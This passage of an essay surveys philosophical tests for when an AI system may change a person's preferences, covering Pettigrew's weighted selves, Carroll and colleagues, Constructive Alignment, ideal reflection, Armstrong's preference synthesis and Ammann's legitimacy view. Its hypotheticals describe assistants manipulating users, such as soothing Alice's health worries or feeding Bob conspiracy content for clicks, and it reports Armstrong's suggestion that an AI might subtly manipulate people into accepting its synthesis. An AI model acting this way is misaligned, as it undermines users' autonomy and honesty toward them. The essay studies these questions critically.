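Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70% agreed that they did. Sugden replies that this sets the bar very low, and that the question opened by telling respondents that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. According to a news report he cites, a British betting firm with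 2.7 million online users had a "panic button" that gamblers used to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week. That is about one in 900 each week, or up to 6% a year if nobody used it twice. The figure is hard to interpret, since the gamblers with the worst self-control may be the least likely to press the button.

### Decisions that change what people care about

Mary's insurance is a small matter. The philosopher L. A. Paul has written about much larger changes, which she calls transformative experiences. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what someone values, as becoming a parent or emigrating often does.

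Pettigrew gives the example of a person who has no children and prefers it that way. She values having time for her friends and money for causes she cares about. She has also talked to enough parents to know that if she adopted a child, she would bond with the child so strongly that she would prefer being a parent. She would be glad of the government's choice whether it nudged her into adopting or left her alone.

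Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test is indeterminate for decisions like this one, because people might be happy with either choice. They think comparing welfare directly might settle some of these cases, but acknowledge serious questions about incommensurability, the possibility that two very different lives share no common scale. If the lives can't be compared, the government would be deciding what sort of person she becomes, and she would be grateful for either decision.

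### The case for the earlier self

One reason to side with the earlier self is that, like natural Bob, she has not been shaped by the system. She is also the only one who can refuse the change, because it has already happened by the time the later self gives an opinion.

Carroll and colleagues show that a system can gain by changing a person's values even if its objective counts only the values the person starts with. Such an objective may also appeal to engineers because it seems to remove any reason for the system to change those values. Their counterexample, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

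An assistant that served Derek's original values would get him writing and keep him writing. Carroll and colleagues score each step of the resulting life at −10 by the values he would then have. The total would be −1,000 after a hundred steps and −10,000 after a thousand, while the earlier Derek's approval would stay the same. So there is no limit to how miserable a system can make someone while perfectly following his original wishes.

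The younger Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted to be a poet anyway. That would be a good reason for the later Derek to keep writing if he were unhappy but still committed to poetry, like many poets, but he no longer wants the life at all. Anyone who wants to keep him writing has to claim that his younger self may bind him, and most of us would not accept that claim from a friend who kept pushing us towards a career we had come to hate.

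Deferring to the earlier self can also cause lock-in. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns what he values at the outset and serves those values from then on. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even though he would have come to question them in time. The earlier self is also not always free of outside influence, since "earlier" usually means whenever the system learned what the person wanted. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist at that point, serving his earlier self would mean reinforcing those beliefs.

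### The case for the later self

The later self knows what the new life is like and has to live it. Carroll and colleagues describe the intuition that people generally refine their wants and judgements over time, so the best assessment of a course of events is retrospective. Much of education depends on retrospective approval. For example, few ten-year-olds would choose the piano lessons that some of them are grateful for at thirty.

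But people can be glad they did things they had no good reason to do. Pettigrew retells an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, in which Deborah has a virus and is deciding when to become pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. Yet if she goes ahead now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait, because she would not exchange him for the child she would have had later. Her future gladness is still a bad reason to conceive now. Nobody has deceived or pressured Deborah, so even sincere and well-informed approval afterwards can fail to justify a choice.

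Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, object to later approval on political grounds. They take earlier work by Paul and Sunstein to say that a nudge is acceptable if people assent to it afterwards, and argue that such a rule authorises officials to manipulate people for their own good. They discuss a proposal that cafeterias use smaller plates to correct a visual illusion that leads people to take too much food. Its proponents noted that customers were just as satisfied. Fabian and Dold point to other research suggesting that people use the size of a plate to judge how much it is normal to eat. If so, small plates might introduce a bias instead of removing one. The customers' satisfaction is consistent with both explanations, and nobody had established that they wanted to eat less.

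Fabian and Dold would instead have nudgers look for "agentic" preferences, which people develop by trying out a way of life and learning from how it feels. For example, a would-be astronaut who keeps skipping the gym but loves her astrochemistry course may discover that she would be happier doing research on the ground. Preferences formed this way should be more stable than a reaction to a cafeteria's layout. But they might still depend on a recommender system, which could supply a large share of the experiences people learn from.

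### Asking both selves

An obvious fix is to require approval both before and after the change. This protects natural Bob, who would refuse beforehand, and Derek, who would object afterwards. It also stops the government from nudging the contented non-parent. The drawback is that it would stop the trainer from nudging tired Diana, if her wish to be left alone counts as a refusal.

Pettigrew argues that the repair also allows nudges that it should rule out. Suppose someone greatly values the prospect of being a parent, and values remaining child-free almost as much. If she adopts, she will come to value her life as a parent very little, and the child-free life even less. She would approve of a nudge towards adoption both before and after adopting, because she ranks parenthood first at both times. But the nudge would take her from a life she values highly to one she hardly values, so she would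 do better to stay child-free, with slight regret.

The repair fails here because it depends only on which option each self prefers, not on how much each self values the life she has. Pettigrew's own proposal depends on both.

### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew treats a person as a collection of selves at different times. Whoever is making the decision now decides on behalf of all of them, somewhat as a government decides for citizens who disagree. Each self has a local utility for a possible life, which measures how much that self values the whole of it from beginning to end. The present self gives each self a weight and adds up the results:

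G(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o)

Here o is a possible life, uᵢ(o) is the value self i puts on it, and wᵢ is the weight of that self, with the weights adding up to one. Only the selves who exist in a given life count towards its total. Pettigrew calls G the person's global utility and argues that she should use it to make her decisions. A nudge is legitimate if it leads to the option with the higher global utility, both by the weights she gives her selves before the nudge and by those she gives them after it.

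Pettigrew illustrates the test with these numbers, where the happy parent is the person who would come to love being a parent and the unhappy parent is the one who would come to think poorly of it:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

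If either of them doesn't adopt, her values stay the same. Pettigrew supposes that each gives her present self three times as much weight as she gives her future self, so the weights are ¾ and ¼.

For the happy parent, adopting scores (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38. Remaining child-free scores 12 whatever the weights, because her values never change in that life. Adopting therefore scores higher before the nudge, even though her present self prefers to be child-free. It also scores higher afterwards, at more than 68, if she then gives most of the weight to the parent she has become. Pettigrew accepts the conclusion that the government may nudge her.

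For the unhappy parent, adopting scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99, and remaining child-free scores 120. The nudge is therefore illegitimate, even though she would have ranked parenthood first at both times.

The first of these verdicts may be hard to accept, because many people will feel that a government should not steer a contented woman into motherhood, however much she would enjoy it. Pettigrew would reply that she herself would favour it if she were choosing on behalf of her whole life. That depends on how much weight she actually gives her future self. If she gave it less than one-thirtieth of the total, adopting would score below 12 and the nudge would fail the test. The threshold is so low because the parent in this example values adopting so highly.

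The verdict also depends on comparing how strongly different selves feel. The future parent's 128 counts for more than the present self's 12 only if both use the same scale. Suppose parents talk in more extreme terms, so that the later self's numbers should all be ten times smaller. She would still prefer parenthood to her other option by the same ratio, but adopting would now score 6 + 3.2 = 9.2, and the nudge would fail. Asking the parent which life she prefers would not reveal which scale is right. Paul and Sunstein raise this difficulty about incommensurable lives, and it must be resolved before anyone can use the formula.

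#### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew lets people choose their weights within limits. They must give every self at least some weight, unless they find that self's values morally abhorrent. For example, a vegetarian who now finds eating meat morally abhorrent can ignore the past self who valued it. People may also owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to a future self whom the decision will affect most. Within these limits, they are free to give less weight to selves they don't recognise themselves in.

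These rules can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If natural Bob gave the conspiracy theorist he would become 10% of the weight, ten steps of conspiracy content would score (0.9 × −1,000) + (0.1 × 1,000) = −800, against 100 for doing nothing, so the system should leave him alone. Tired Diana, with identical numbers, might identify with her energised self and give her 60% of the weight. Regular nudges to exercise would then score 200, so she would favour them beforehand. With these numbers, influence scores higher than doing nothing only when the later self gets more than 55% of the weight.

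So Pettigrew's test can protect Bob while letting the trainer nudge Diana, but this result depends entirely on the weights. Such a weight is close to a preference about future preferences, since it reflects how much say Diana wants the person she would become to have in her life. Anyone unsure whether to trust people's meta-preferences would have the same doubts about their weights.

The weights are also difficult to find out. Pettigrew suggests learning them from what people say, their past choices, and what is known about others. If someone says she doesn't recognise herself in the parent she would become, that is good evidence that the parent would get little weight. Governments already need this sort of information for ordinary nudges. For example, whether it is right to nudge a worker to raise his pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month depends partly on how much he cares about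 his retired self.

Many people have never thought about such weights. Pettigrew holds that a nudge may still be legitimate if there is strong evidence that they would set their weights in its favour. If they would not, or if there is no fact about what they would do, he thinks the nudge is wrong even if they are glad of it later. On a common account, people are autonomous if they endorse, on reflection, both their ends and how they came to have them. A grateful parent may well meet this condition, so Pettigrew bases the objection on power rather than autonomy. He argues that a government that may shape its citizens' ends is likely to abuse the privilege, and suggests that this may apply to any actor with great power over someone's life. That might well include a company whose assistant advises people every day.

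### Constructive Alignment

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, who presented *Constructive Alignment* at a workshop in January 2026, let the later self judge but add other safeguards. In their framework, an AI system tries to improve its best estimate of a person's well-being over a whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of events, preferences and beliefs up to some final time T. Five constraints limit how it may do so:

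- Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, from passing urges to lasting values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person may be when she looks back from her final state.
- Bounded influence limits how far her preferences may depart from what they would have been under some baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences are not expected to grow.
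- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep more of her options open the less sure it is of what she wants.

Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences. The term is misleading, because designers would set the constraints and the mathematics includes no test of whether the person wants them. The constraints would forbid the system from helping a user who wanted a sudden and complete change of outlook.

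The endorsement constraint is D(τ; θ_T) < ε, where τ is the trajectory, θ_T is the person's final preference state and ε is how much dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. D is high if the person, judging by her final preferences, thinks some readily available change to the trajectory would have been better. Once Alice has come to love fast food, she wouldn't think this, so the assistant that soothed her would easily satisfy the constraint. Judging from the final state can even give a system an incentive to shape that state. The other four constraints have to protect against this.

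Inner coherence is not much help, because soothing worried Alice would make her more coherent by ending her conflict with herself about burgers. Epistemic integrity is more useful. This constraint would rule out reassuring her by understating the risks to her health, which would add to her factual errors, and it would also rule out showing Bob false conspiracy theories. But an assistant could also calm Alice by changing the subject whenever she brought up her health, which need not add to her errors. Under empowerment, the system would have to avoid locking in a particular future for her, but only while it remained unsure of what she wanted.

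That leaves bounded influence, which Kanwal and Tran intend as the main guard against manipulation. At each time t, they measure the distance Δ(t) between the preferences expected under the system's policy and those expected under the baseline. They then require that

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

The cap δ_max, which they describe as a limit on the speed of change, as written limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment. A system could therefore move the person that full distance in one step. The budget B restricts lasting changes most, because a permanent shift counts against it again at every later step. It would restrain the assistant that permanently altered Alice's tastes, but it would be equally strict with an assistant that gave the mushroom-hater the lasting taste for mushrooms she had wanted.

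Kanwal and Tran openly leave most of the details unspecified, including how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure dissatisfaction, conflict or distance, how to estimate factual error, and how large any of the limits should be. They also don't fix the baseline, which might be minimal intervention in one setting and, in education, what a human tutor would have done. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction, because staying close to it would keep the person close to those preferences.

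They also judge endorsement at a single final time T for simplicity, and mention that one could require it over a longer window instead. The choice of T could easily change the verdict. Alice may endorse everything the assistant did after three months of eating burgers without guilt, but she may not after ten years, with her health much worse.

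## Judging a change by what the person would endorse on ideal reflection

Neither the earlier nor the later Alice is well placed to judge what her assistant did. When she asked for help with her diet, she had never known a life free of worry about her health. She now enjoys that life, but she has spent months with an assistant that soothes her whenever she worries. Many philosophers would instead ask what Alice would think if she knew all the relevant facts, had plenty of time and was under no pressure.

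### From ideal observers to extrapolated volition

Roderick Firth proposed a version of this idea in 1952 as an account of morality. He held that calling an act right means, roughly, that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, pictures them vividly and has no personal stake in the matter. In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt replaced the observer with the person herself. He counted a person's desire as rational if she would still have it after going over the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. Peter Railton added that we should ask what the well-informed version of a person would want for her as she actually is. For example, a fully informed Alice would not need a doctor's advice, but she would want the actual Alice to get some.

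In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would act on these wishes only where they agreed.

An example in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) shows the appeal of asking what a person would want on ideal reflection. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that the marriage would be doomed. Her actual wish is a poor guide to what would be good for her, and what she would want if she knew better seems a much safer guide.

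Ideal reflection can also overrule a later self's approval of a change, or an earlier self's refusal, when either rests on ignorance. Influenced Bob's love of conspiracy content probably depends on his believing it, and if he knew the facts, he would presumably side with natural Bob. Tired Diana may have forgotten how good she feels after a workout, and if she were better informed, she might welcome the nudge.

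Ideal reflection helps less when people already know the facts. Deborah knows about the virus both before and after she has her child, and more time to think may not reconcile her earlier reasons for waiting with her later gladness that she didn't. Someone would still have to decide whether to idealise Deborah as she was before having the child or as she is afterwards, and the theories differ on this. Pettigrew's reading of the "as judged by themselves" test idealises the person after the nudge, whereas Yudkowsky's extrapolation starts from people as they are now.

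### Armstrong's synthesis of preferences

Nobody can interview an ideal self, so an engineer would have to work out its views from the person's present ones. Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, set out a research agenda for doing something like this in 2019. The goal is a single utility function, meaning a rule that scores every possible outcome, for one person at one time. The procedure has four main steps:

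1. Find the person's partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. The AI looks for these in the person's own mental models, because behaviour alone can't reveal them, and records how strongly she holds each one. It can fill gaps by asking short hypothetical questions. Armstrong rules out long ones, which might create the preferences they were supposed to uncover.
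2. Sort them by level. At the bottom are preferences about the world and about the kind of person she is. Above these are her meta-preferences about them, and at the top are her preferences about how to combine all the rest, such as a philosopher's wish for a simple system.
3. Generalise them. The AI groups similar preferences, extends them to situations she has never considered, and puts them on a common scale.
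4. Combine them from the top level down. Her preferences about the method come first, and they settle how to combine the level below. Her meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights of her ordinary preferences, and the weighted sum of those is her utility function.

Suppose a woman's liking for celebrity gossip has a weight of 7 and her liking for novels a weight of 4. She wishes she cared less about gossip, and by default this wish lowers the weight of gossip by 2, which leaves it ahead by 5 to 4. But she also thinks that her considered wishes should count double. The AI applies that preference first, so the deduction becomes 4 and gossip falls to 3, below novels. A small difference in how much her wishes count has reversed the result. Armstrong admits that the choice of how strong a meta-preference must be to change the method is somewhat arbitrary.

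Armstrong's idealisation is more modest than Brandt's. It would remove preferences that rest on factual mistakes, but a bigot who was content to be one would still get a bigoted utility function. People's preferences would become more ideal only to the extent that their own meta-preferences favour it.

The agenda also gives priority to a person's earlier self over later ones. Because the utility function describes a person at a particular time, an AI that used it to judge its influence on Alice would rely on the values she had when she asked for help, with their inconsistencies resolved. That risks locking in those values, and Armstrong acknowledged that it is hard to leave room for moral growth under this approach. He also expected people to object when a machine told them what they really preferred. He suggested that if the synthesis were safe enough, we might want the AI to manipulate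 people subtly into accepting it. Anyone who hoped to use the synthesis as a test for manipulation would have to reject that suggestion.

### Steiner's criticisms

Charlie Steiner sympathised with the project but thought Armstrong had designed too much of it by hand. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), he compared the agenda to early image recognition. Researchers spent years devising features and rules that humans could understand, and then much larger models with almost no hand-designed features did better. He suspected that value learning would go the same way.

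Steiner also thought that much of the work was hidden in the first step, extracting partial preferences. To do this, an AI has to work out how the person pictures the world when holding a given preference, and that may require a general ability to understand people. Armstrong conceded to another critic that the machine learning of the time could not do such tasks. The objection is somewhat weaker now than in 2019, because language models can interview people about what they want, as in the study by Popowski and colleagues.

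His criticism of the higher levels has held up better. Steiner wrote that people often say things about how to reason about their values that would be "disastrous if implemented", so he would trust an untested AI less with each added layer of such reasoning. Armstrong himself had noticed, for example, that some people have a meta-preference to believe any theory that sounds convincing to them. If an AI accepted that meta-preference as stated, a persuasive chatbot would have permission to change these people's minds about almost anything.

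Armstrong's agenda contains a partial answer. The AI combines all of a person's preferences, so a strong ordinary wish, such as that nobody should die, would shift the result away from a catastrophe that seemed to follow from some careless principle. Elsewhere, he said he would give more weight to people's ordinary preferences when their meta-preferences were terrible. This is reasonable, but the designer then has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible. The approach also offers little protection against small changes, because most people have no strong preference against something like a gradual shift in their taste in news.

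One commenter on Steiner's post pointed out that if a large model learns the whole procedure, as his comparison suggests, the resulting account of a person's preferences might be unintelligible to her. She could not then correct it or check whether the AI had used it honestly.

### Who sets the conditions of reflection

Franklin and colleagues objected that the conditions of ideal reflection are themselves meta-preferences. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about attempts to correct errors in people's preferences. A list of someone's preferences doesn't specify what counts as "full information" or which conditions distort a choice, so whoever does the correcting has to bring in a view about what is good for people.

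The philosopher David Enoch goes further and asks why anyone who thinks value depends on our attitudes should idealise them at all. Sobel recounts Enoch's example of a watch. It makes sense to check the battery before trusting a watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a fresh battery couldn't make the reading more accurate. Similarly, if something is good for Alice only because she wants it, it's unclear what we are correcting when we correct her wants.

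Sobel's reply is the best available. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes most, the tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. He can justify these steps without knowing which flavour ought to win, because they are meant to show her what each one is really like. In the same way, information shows people what the other things they might want are really like. Sobel argues that if someone wants a thing only because she has a false picture of it, then in a sense she doesn't want the thing itself.

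This gives a principled reason to include facts, and it would probably be enough to condemn Alice's assistant if her contentment depended on not knowing about the risks. It gives less support to the other usual conditions, such as calm. Calm might help people see their options accurately, but so might strong feeling. Franklin and colleagues cite research finding that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. A designer who always consulted the calm version of a user would need another reason to prefer it. Enoch was not persuaded either, and replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

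### Reflection that could go either way

The ice cream test works because tasting one flavour hardly changes how a person will respond to the next. Larger experiences can change how she responds to later ones. Sobel had himself argued in earlier work that nobody could get an accurate impression of all her possible first kisses, because after the first few she would no longer be someone who had never kissed anyone. The order in which a person learns things could therefore affect what she ends up preferring, even if she eventually learns them all.

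A man who has talked to an AI companion every evening for a year might lose interest in his old friends. To judge this change, his ideal self would need a vivid sense of both ways of living, and his judgment could depend on which he experienced first. The companion might seem hollow if he began by reliving his friendships, while his friends might seem careless and self-absorbed if he began with a year of the companion's patience. He could reach either judgment with the same facts and without making a mistake.

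Asking the man which way of reflecting he trusts may not settle the question, because he may never have thought about it, or may be as torn about this as he is about his friends. Asking which procedure his ideal self would choose is circular, because we need a procedure to find out who that is. It also doesn't help much if a procedure leads him to approve of it, since a cult can usually produce members who think that joining was the wisest thing they ever did. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, concluded that we can't choose between idealisations without looking at their results, which means already having some standard for judging them.

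The best reply is that we may not have to choose between ways of reflecting, since the choice wouldn't matter if nearly every sensible one led to the same verdict. This is why Yudkowsky wanted his AI to act only where extrapolated wishes agreed. Many changes might get a clear verdict this way. It is hard to think of a sensible way of reflecting that would leave Bob glad that a machine had deceived him for clicks, or make a student regret learning to read.

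But convergence is a demanding requirement. The test might give no verdict on the man with the AI companion, whose case is closer than Bob's to the ones designers face. The reply also depends on which procedures count as "sensible". Brainwashing must be excluded, and we can't exclude it merely by saying that people wouldn't endorse it on reflection.

Another worry is that a fully informed self might be so unlike the actual person that she would have no reason to listen to it. Sobel thinks this is overstated. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to reject their advice because a better-informed opinion wasn't really one's own. That seems right when the adviser knows a little more than we do, but less so when she knows everything and has values we can't understand. For judging a recommender, it may be wiser to imagine the user after she has slept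 well, looked at the evidence and talked with friends. This standard would lack some of the theory's authority, but we could test our guess about what users would endorse by letting some of them do these things.

### Whether there is anything to find

This test assumes that reflection would reveal something about the person. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, shares Sugden's doubt that people have "purified" preferences beneath their errors. Psychologists have found that people mostly construct their preferences when they have to choose. A vegetarian choosing among unfamiliar dishes in a Chinese restaurant may make up her ranking on the spot, and it might have been different if the menu had used another font, so an economist who claimed to have purified her preferences would be inventing them.

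Hausman doesn't think this rules out every correction. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. She wants wine and doesn't want poison, so her choice is a mistake by her own standards. He contrasts her with a friend who is close to being diabetic and takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a party. The friend knows what she is eating and regrets it in the morning, but Hausman sees no good reason to call her morning preference the true one and her evening preference a distortion.

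A defender of ideal reflection can accept the psychology. The theory requires only that there be a fact about what the person would conclude if she reflected properly, not that she already have a finished ranking in her head. There can likewise be a fact about how someone would vote on a question she has never considered. Hausman's own example suggests such facts exist, since he thinks the vegetarian is unlikely to order a steak whatever font the menu uses.

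But if a font can change what she wants for dinner, the details of a reflection procedure could surely change what she concludes about her life. Hausman's evidence therefore strengthens the worry about conflicting verdicts. It suggests that people's reflective judgements will be firm where they have long-standing commitments and unsettled elsewhere. This is a problem for the test because a recommender is likely to have the most influence on unsettled judgements.

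Hausman would stop looking for true preferences and rely on rules of thumb about what is usually good for people. A cafeteria can put the fruit in front of the mousse because fruit is healthier, health is good, and the mousse has no comparable advantage. He thinks these rough rules are enough because nudges are weak and anyone who wants the mousse can still take it. That defence is harder to extend to conversational AI, given how far the chatbots in experiments by Costello and colleagues shifted people's beliefs. Rules of thumb also don't cover questions such as whether a person should prefer chess to dancing.

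### Asking whether a change is a gain in wisdom

If nobody can specify the end point of ideal reflection, it might be easier to ask whether a particular change is a step forward. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built a procedure around this question in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They wanted to combine many people's values without simply averaging them, because averaging would discard what some people had learned and others hadn't yet.

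"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" defines a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second check expresses a value. In the study, a chatbot interviewed participants about how an AI should answer a difficult request, asked about meaningful choices they had made themselves, and summarised the value behind each answer on a card. Participants then compared pairs of cards and said which value was wiser in that situation. Their judgments form a "moral graph", in which each link records a situation and a move from one value to another judged wiser.

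On their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in some situation if she no longer needs B once she has learned to choose by A. She may no longer need B because A makes clear what was really important about it, or because A balances it against other things that matter. For example, honesty and tact often conflict, and someone who learns to choose by respect for the other person may then see when each should come first.

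Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, one of them from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. The values of people with relevant experience, including women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had identified these people as experts.

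That last result matters most for the dispute between earlier and later selves. It suggests that people can sometimes recognise a better value before having the experience that taught it to someone else. If so, a person can sometimes see the merits of a change beforehand more clearly than Paul's transformative experiences might suggest.

This evidence is limited. Participants judged how an AI should advise someone else, and the study didn't follow people through a change in their own values. Feeling well represented is also a form of satisfaction, which is a weak test when a chatbot has helped put the person's values into words. The definition of wisdom can also be hard to apply. Once Alice has learned to choose food by what puts her at ease, she may feel that she no longer needs to choose by what is healthy. To deny that this is a gain in wisdom, we have to say that being at ease hasn't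 captured what was important about health, and the later Alice might disagree.

*Full-Stack Alignment*, on which Edelman and Klingefjord both worked, extends the approach to companies, markets and governments. It calls for AI systems that can distinguish a change of values that someone would endorse "upon reflection and with further deliberation" from one that results from outside pressure or manipulation. One test is whether the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one, or explains how to reconcile two that conflict. This test doesn't require describing a perfect adviser, and it lets people explain why a change was an improvement, which a ranking of preferences alone does not.

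A series of small steps could still lead somewhere the person would have rejected at the start, even if each step corrects a real omission in the one before. The order of the steps could matter as much as it does for the man with the AI companion. Edelman and colleagues describe this kind of work as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Their main worked example is the 2024 moral graph.

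### Standards written in words

AI developers usually describe in ordinary language how their models should behave. Edelman and colleagues object that such texts leave too much open, including OpenAI's public Model Spec and the written principles used to train models in constitutional AI. For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether the model should give them so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

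A developer could add that the model should let people rely on it only in ways they would endorse on reflection. This would improve on "helpful", since the model would have to consider more than what the student wants at midnight. But it would also have to decide how much to assume she knows when she reflects, and whether to imagine her the next morning or ten years into her career. She might be glad she got the answers when she sees her grade, but regret it in her first job.

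Vague wording helps here because it lets a model consider details that no fixed procedure for reflection would fully anticipate. This student may be training to be a nurse and facing an exam on drug doses, or she may be taking film history because she needs the credit. The model could also ask her what she wants from the course. However, Edelman and colleagues note that the longer a person talks with an AI system, the harder it is to distinguish preferences she would have stated herself from suggestions she has simply accepted.

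## The view that the process of change matters, not the endorsement

If it is hard to tell which of a person's stated preferences are her own, her endorsement of a change may be weak evidence that the change was acceptable. Some researchers would therefore judge a change by how it came about.

Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, defends a view of this kind in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays from 2023. In her main example, two people come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that there is something in the music he can't hear yet. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love it. Elsa doesn't care for jazz either, but she comes to love it after joining a cult that venerates it and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it.

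Ammann concludes that the problem with Elsa's change is the process that produced it. There is nothing wrong with loving jazz, and asking the two of them wouldn't reveal the problem, since both would probably say they were glad. Ammann calls a change legitimate if the way it came about meets acceptable standards. She takes the term from political philosophy, where a government that won a fair election can be legitimate and still govern badly.

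Ammann's main standard is self-determination, which depends on how far the person directs the process herself and whether she can still slow it, stop it or change its course. Daniel could have given up after any concert. He also had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, a faint sense of something valuable that he couldn't yet fully appreciate. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to turn back.

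This standard does not require choosing between a person's earlier and later selves. Alice asked her assistant for encouragement, but it soothed her instead. She probably never noticed, and so could not correct it. In Ammann's view, that counts against the change no matter how content Alice is now.

The standard gives a less clear answer about Finley, Ammann's third jazz lover. Finley has no strong view of jazz until a recommender system starts showing videos about it, and within weeks is obsessed, reading books on jazz and going to concerts. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to explore jazz either. The company's commercial interests shaped the feed, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. Ammann finds the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. That is fair, but this is also the most common of the three cases and the one where a designer would most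 want advice.

Ammann presents her account as a starting point. She says that legitimacy may come in degrees and that self-determination can't settle every case, and she plans to test the idea on parenting and education. These will be difficult cases, because small children don't choose to learn to share and can't easily stop their parents from teaching them.

### Objections to self-determination

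One reader who commented on the essays tried a series of rules and found a problem with each. People take on the values of almost any group they join, often by pretending at first, so social pressure alone can't make a change illegitimate. Perhaps the illegitimate changes are those that interfere physically with the brain, as heroin does. But antidepressants do that too, so perhaps it matters whether the person takes the drug voluntarily. Someone might take a drug voluntarily and have a terrible reaction nobody warned them about, so perhaps they must also have accepted its predictable effects.

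Even that isn't enough, because being able to change course protects people only while they still want to. The commenter showed this with a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1% more like a mass murderer. He understands the offer and accepts. Each pill makes him slightly more willing to take the next, though nobody deceives or forces him and he is free to stop after any of them. The example is far-fetched, but a person who can close an app on any evening may be in a similar position.

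Another commenter thought a change could be acceptable without being legitimate, and compared such a change to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Someone entering a strict rehabilitation clinic might want the staff to ignore her if she asks to leave. She directs the process by giving up her power to stop it, so the two parts of Ammann's standard are in conflict.

The commenter would allow such a change if both the present person and a wiser, better-informed version of her approved. Ammann saw the appeal of this but doubted that there is always a single wiser self, or that we could know what it would accept. She admitted that her view would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, because nobody would have had a say in the change. She accepted this because she thought giving up on legitimacy would risk something much worse.

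### Causing change and blocking it

Ammann argues that developers must avoid both causing illegitimate change and preventing legitimate change. She made the same case in a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*.

She uses the idea of performative power to explain how AI systems might cause illegitimate change. Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced it as a measure of how far a company can change the behaviour of the people on its platform. A company with a lot of this power can predict what people will want and also make those predictions come true, whereas a company with little can only try to predict. For example, an assistant that orders someone's dinner could guess right more often by gradually narrowing their tastes to burgers and fries.

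One commenter replied that most recommenders simply pick whatever a person is most likely to click on next, and that clickbait may make people less predictable over time. Ammann agreed that prediction alone doesn't explain the pressure towards simpler tastes, which also depends on companies profiting from predictable customers.

Her account of blocked change draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who describes how people can lose sight of what they care about once they have a measure for it. A curious student who starts watching her grade average may stop noticing things that are worth learning but don't raise it. Ammann expects AI to make this worse. A manager reading job applications sometimes discovers halfway through what she is looking for, but she doesn't get that chance if software scores the applications by fixed criteria. Similarly, an assistant that suggested only hobbies suited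 to Daniel's existing values would never have sent him back to the concert hall.

Ammann considers this a wrong and not just a missed opportunity. Following John Stuart Mill, she argues that people have often been mistaken about what matters, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds. The process view has an advantage here over asking people afterwards, because someone whose assistant has kept her away from jazz has no change to approve or regret and may be perfectly satisfied.

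### Christman's history test

The philosopher John Christman also thinks that the history of a desire matters, but he lets the person judge that history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions Christman proposed in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to that process, or would not have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

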